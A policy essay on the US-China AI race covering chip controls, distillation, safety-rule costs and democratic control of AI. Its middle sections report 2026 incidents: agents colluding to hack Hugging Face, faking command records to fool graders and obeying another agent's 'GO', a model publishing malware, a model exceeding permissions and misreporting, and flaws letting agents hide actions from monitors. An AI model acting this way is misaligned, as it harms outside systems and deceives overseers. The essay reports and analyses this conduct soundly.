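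Renting is the biggest channel for Chinese access to restricted AI chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

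### How a lead leaks away

Researchers estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference between this estimate and the observed gap mainly to distillation. It cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. These figures are consistent if each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, so each is worth about 3.25 months, and a fourfold gain saves 6.5 months, half of the 13.

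The scale of distillation seems to be growing. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that an earlier Anthropic investigation found 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes in the model's architecture.

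Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing power needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Copied models may do well on particular tests but worse on other tasks, and very small ones lose much of the original's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a mathematics contest fell from 80 to 29 percent. American companies can also limit copying by offering their best models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

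The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag of a few months as a sign that Chinese companies depend on distillation. That inference is weak, because Epoch explains the same lag by a ratio of computing power that also hasn't changed much.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be quicker than distillation. It would immediately erase the lead that model provided, but the thief would still need chips to run it and would fall behind again when the next model appeared.

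Developers legally give away part of their lead when they release open-weight models and publish research. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. American laboratories also learn from Chinese papers, so this sharing narrows the gap less than it may seem.

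### Whether controls can stretch the lead

The best evidence for Anthropic's case is recent. Since November 19, 2026, Chinese companies have needed an American license to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign datacenters. The threshold is equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Insiders told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship may slip into 2027, partly because American companies now block distillation better. They also said Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

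These forecasts are anonymous, and Moonshot is already looking for ways around the restrictions. cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* reports that the company wants to rent chips in Europe and has turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation. If Moonshot slows down, another of China's many laboratories might take its place.

Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China. How many months of lead that would give depends on how quickly a laboratory with fewer chips can match an older model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every two to three months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Alexander assumed in 2025 that a tenfold advantage was worth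 one to two years. The table applies each estimate to an 11-fold advantage, assuming that China gains nothing from distillation.

| Estimate | Time gained per doubling of the advantage | Lead from 11 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2 to 3 months | 7 to 10 months |
| 80,000 Hours | 3.25 months | 11 months |
| Alexander | 3.6 to 7.2 months | 12 to 25 months |

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible only on Alexander's estimate, which is the oldest and predates the acceleration of 2026. If the computing power needed halves every three months, a 24-month lead would require about 256 times China's computing power. America could probably get such a lead only if it also kept new methods secret, so that Chinese laboratories couldn't use them to make up for their lack of chips.

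Denying chips to China widens America's lead with far fewer chips than building more at home would. Suppose America has 160 units of computing power and China has 10. If five of China's units went to American buyers instead, the ratio would rise from 16 to 33. To reach that ratio only by building, America would need 330 units. JPMorganChase notes that both governments have sometimes tried to widen the gap by restricting the other's access, so America should expect China to retaliate.

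### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls answer that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek announced in September that it was working with Huawei on software for Huawei's chips, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training models on their chips. Such customers bring Huawei revenue, and their engineers can find faults in its chips. A shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese developers to build models that need less hardware. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor for one part of its work.

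But China was trying to become self-sufficient before the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing started its main chip programs years earlier, and Beijing's later reluctance to let companies buy H200s suggests that it would have protected Huawei even without the controls. Progress toward self-sufficiency is also slow, with only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year using Chinese-made memory.

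Alexander considers a subtler argument, that America should keep its lead small because a frightening one could turn domestic chipmaking from perhaps China's fifth national priority into its first. He rejects this as too clever, and notes that anyone who wants a small lead for this reason can't also object to safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink it.

The controls could easily slow China now and speed it up later. If they led China to become self-sufficient in chips in 2033 instead of 2036, they would still make sense to someone who expects general AI in 2030, but not to someone who expects it in 2035.

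Chip export controls also do little to slow China's adoption of AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that open-weight models take less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can gather valuable data without the best chips. China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

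### What safety rules would cost

Companies often warn that safety rules would give China the lead. Alexander, who supports such rules, tried to calculate their cost. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test their models for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

He put the cost of testing at about $25 million for a model that costs $25 billion to $75 billion to train, or at most 0.1 percent of the training cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold.

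He assumes that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. On that assumption, the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days. If they added 10 percent to training costs, more than he estimates, they would shorten it by two weeks to a month. He also says that if Washington let Nvidia sell its advanced chips freely to China, the advantage could fall to about twofold. That would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

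His estimate covers only fairly light rules. A law requiring three months of outside tests before release could delay each model by up to three months, though a company could start training the next one in the meantime.

Alexander also thinks some rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their models' weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. If a security rule delayed American companies by a week but prevented the theft of a model six months ahead of China's, the lead would be much longer than without the rule.

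## Whether the leader could control general AI and use it democratically

A long lead in AI helps a democracy only if people can control the AI and the government that owns it stays answerable to them. Many who want America to be first also assume that the leader will spend its extra time on safety. Events in 2026 are relevant to all three points, although none involved general AI.

### What OpenAI's agents did

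In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had left off some of the usual safeguards for the tests. It meant to isolate each agent (a running copy of a model) from the internet and from the other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

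The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly thought the grading program would check how they got them. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

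Agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading quickly joined it. A few refused. One hesitated to run unauthorized code, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as permission and went ahead. Agents also learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests of this trick. They wanted to fool the grading program, but human investigators rely on the same records.

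Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, under an agreement that didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done worse harm. To read the records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's own review partly covers the question about training. It found that more elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

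### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three break-ins at real organizations and later a fourth. The outside company that built the tests had left the internet connected by mistake, while Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first more or less accepted this explanation. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and says its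 pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January and so went undetected for about seven months.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures went unnoticed.

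### Whether the developers are fixing it

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test.

Some evidence suggests that detection has improved. On September 20 an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July the alarm had come eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they could show within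 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, staff took far longer than that rule allowed.

OpenAI also caught a problem before release. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests the model exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The testing worked as it should, but the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, so progress in ability had made at least one kind of misbehavior worse. Jain also described a trade-off between making a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its limits. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to work alone for weeks.

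Anthropic's results are better in this respect. It recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic designed the test to provoke such behavior, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Anthropic may also have found one of the causes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then became willing to attack simulated outside systems and to tamper with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. If flawed tasks are an important cause, developers can look for and repair them. Anthropic did this in the spring and found problems in more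 than 10 percent of the task sets it was using.

Outsiders can't yet confirm many of these repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this. One of Anthropic's own new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

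These incidents show that the most experienced developers could not predict what their models would do and sometimes took months to notice what they had done. They don't show that general AI would try to seize power. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. Both companies were also running the models with weaker safeguards than customers' models have.

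That matters more for a system that runs in millions of copies. If better safeguards cut the share of copies that seriously misbehave from one in 100 to one in 10,000, about 100 in a million would still do so. An army might cope with 100 separate failures, but the July attack suggests that failures can spread, because most of the agents joined after finding others already at work. This evidence is far from enough to establish Alexandr Wang's doubt that people could control AI a thousand times more capable than they are, but it gives no reason to dismiss that doubt.

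In a fair test, each developer would predict, before releasing a new model, how often it will seriously misbehave in situations that outsiders have written and kept secret. If the predictions were roughly right for three generations of models, and the rate fell as the models became more capable, people who share Tegmark's view would have good reason to think control was catching up. If outsiders kept finding kinds of failure the developer had not expected, Amodei's supporters should doubt that another year or two of safety work would be enough.

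### Whether a lead buys caution

Under the entente theory, a company with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Anthropic adopted a similar idea in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. The policy had included a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

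The change supports the more pessimistic half of the theory, that a company without a lead won't stop. It is much weaker evidence that a company with a lead will stop, because the policy only permits a pause. And a lead over China wouldn't be enough to make a company pause if OpenAI were close behind.

OpenAI's behavior in August doesn't fit the theory well. It paused some of its training for two weeks in reaction to the Hugging Face attack and its Astra model's skill at hacking. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies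 were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI paused even though its main rival was close and, as far as it knew, not slowing down.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Despite its earlier confidence, Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

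These pauses are evidence against the strong claim that companies can't be careful without a long lead. But they were short. OpenAI's two total about 25 days, a small part of a six-to-nine-month American lead over China. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety, at least 14 times as long as those 25 days. A company willing to pause for a month may still refuse to pause for a year unless it is far ahead or its rivals stop too.

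The best evidence for the theory is probably what Anthropic did in April, when it had Mythos Preview and expected other developers to need six to 12 months to match it. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it repaired them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. A company with close rivals might not have done all that. However, Anthropic doesn't mention its lead as a reason for these decisions. It says that it was producing flawed tasks faster than staff could check them, and that Mythos had made it a target for well-resourced attackers.

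In its August account, Anthropic distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety before speed from a slowdown across the whole field. It thinks a field-wide slowdown requires verifiable coordination between industry and government, and it wants that coordination as soon as possible. So although Anthropic tied its own pauses to having a lead, it doesn't expect leads alone to slow the field.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing how long they held each model between the end of training and release, and how far ahead they thought they were at the time. If a company held models back for four months when it was nine months ahead, but for only three weeks when a rival drew level, that would be good evidence that a lead makes companies more cautious. If the delays mostly followed accidents, regardless of the lead, governments would improve safety more through inspections and compulsory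 incident reports than by trying to lengthen the lead.

### How automation removes the need for cooperation

Better control over AI would increase the danger of misuse, because a system that reliably obeys its operators will obey bad ones too. Amodei fears that a president could use a drone army to stay in office. An illegal seizure of power now needs many people, any of whom might refuse or tell a reporter, and drones could replace them.

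If a secret plan needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly will. If automated forces reduce the number to ten, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative because real people influence each other, but automation could make exposure less likely even if the few remaining officers were just as honest as before.

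Surveillance has a similar limit. American agencies can legally buy much of the data that people share with private companies, but they have never had enough staff to read it all. Spending one hour a month on each of 330 million Americans would take about two million full-time officials. A small staff running a general model could do much of that reading. Amodei warns that such a system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life, a capability lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

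Automated surveillance probably needs much less than general AI, and it doesn't need to be accurate. A list of supposed dissidents that was wrong 10 percent of the time would be poor evidence in a fair trial, but it could frighten people effectively. Automated forces are further off, since they need factories as well as reliable software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was about these same two uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its two bans, and the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its models.

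The government and Anthropic both had a democratic argument. Voters elect the government and can remove it, but they never elected Anthropic to decide how the army fights. However, "any lawful purpose" is weak protection when the law already allows agencies to buy personal data in bulk. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, so the company was not objecting to such weapons in principle.

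The break with Anthropic showed that a company can refuse the government, and that the government can punish the company and look for another supplier. It didn't settle what the government may do with AI. Connecting a replacement model caused some delay, but that kind of protection lasts only until the new model is connected or every supplier agrees to the government's terms.

### Safeguards under a strategy of superiority

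Amodei doesn't want to rely on companies' refusals either. He worries that it isn't safe to fully entrust AI to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. For companies, he points to bodies like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The table lists his main proposals for governments and some ways those proposals could fail.

| Safeguard | What it would do | How it could fail |
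|---|---|---|
| An off switch held by judges or a legal panel | Let someone outside the chain of command stop autonomous weapons | Judges may not hear of a secret operation in time |
| Weapons trained to respond to legitimate authority | Replace some of the refusals that soldiers provide | An impostor may convince the system |
| A ban on fully autonomous weapons at home, including for police | Keep them from being turned on citizens | The weapons would still exist for use abroad |
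| An end to bulk purchases of personal data for analysis | Deprive mass surveillance of much of its material | Agencies may have other sources |
| A right to AI as capable as the government's | Help people facing legal or regulatory action | People who don't know about the surveillance can't contest it |

The July attack shows a risk in training weapons to recognize legitimate authority. An agent that doubted its orders accepted a "GO" from another agent that had no authority, and OpenAI admits that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. A switch controlled by a judge seems safer, provided it works without the weapon's cooperation.

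A strategy of military superiority could weaken all of these safeguards. If the country must stay ahead to survive, any check that causes delay looks like help for the enemy, and the treatment of Anthropic suggests how officials may respond to a supplier that imposes one. The most powerful systems would also be the most secret, so courts and legislatures would find them hard to supervise. Amodei wants every member of his coalition to adopt safeguards like these, but allies would struggle to discipline an America with the superiority he hopes for. They would keep some leverage while America needed their chipmaking machines.

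Amodei's supporters can point out that democracies have kept large armies and nuclear weapons under civilian control for decades, but those forces needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and automation could remove that need. Their better answer is that giving up superiority would not remove the danger, because a country that came second could still watch its own citizens and would need the same laws. The objection is therefore mainly that the race could put the weapons in service before the safeguards become law.

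Critics of the strategy would have less reason to worry if Congress banned domestic use and closed the data loophole before the Pentagon had large autonomous forces. The Pentagon could also run an exercise, with judges and members of Congress watching, in which an automated unit receives an unlawful order, a forged court approval and then a real judge's order to stop. If the unit rejected the forgery and stopped within minutes in nearly every trial, that would be evidence that the law could still restrain it. If officials exempted such units from the rules because China was too close behind, Amodei's supporters would have to accept that the race was undermining the safeguards they relied on.
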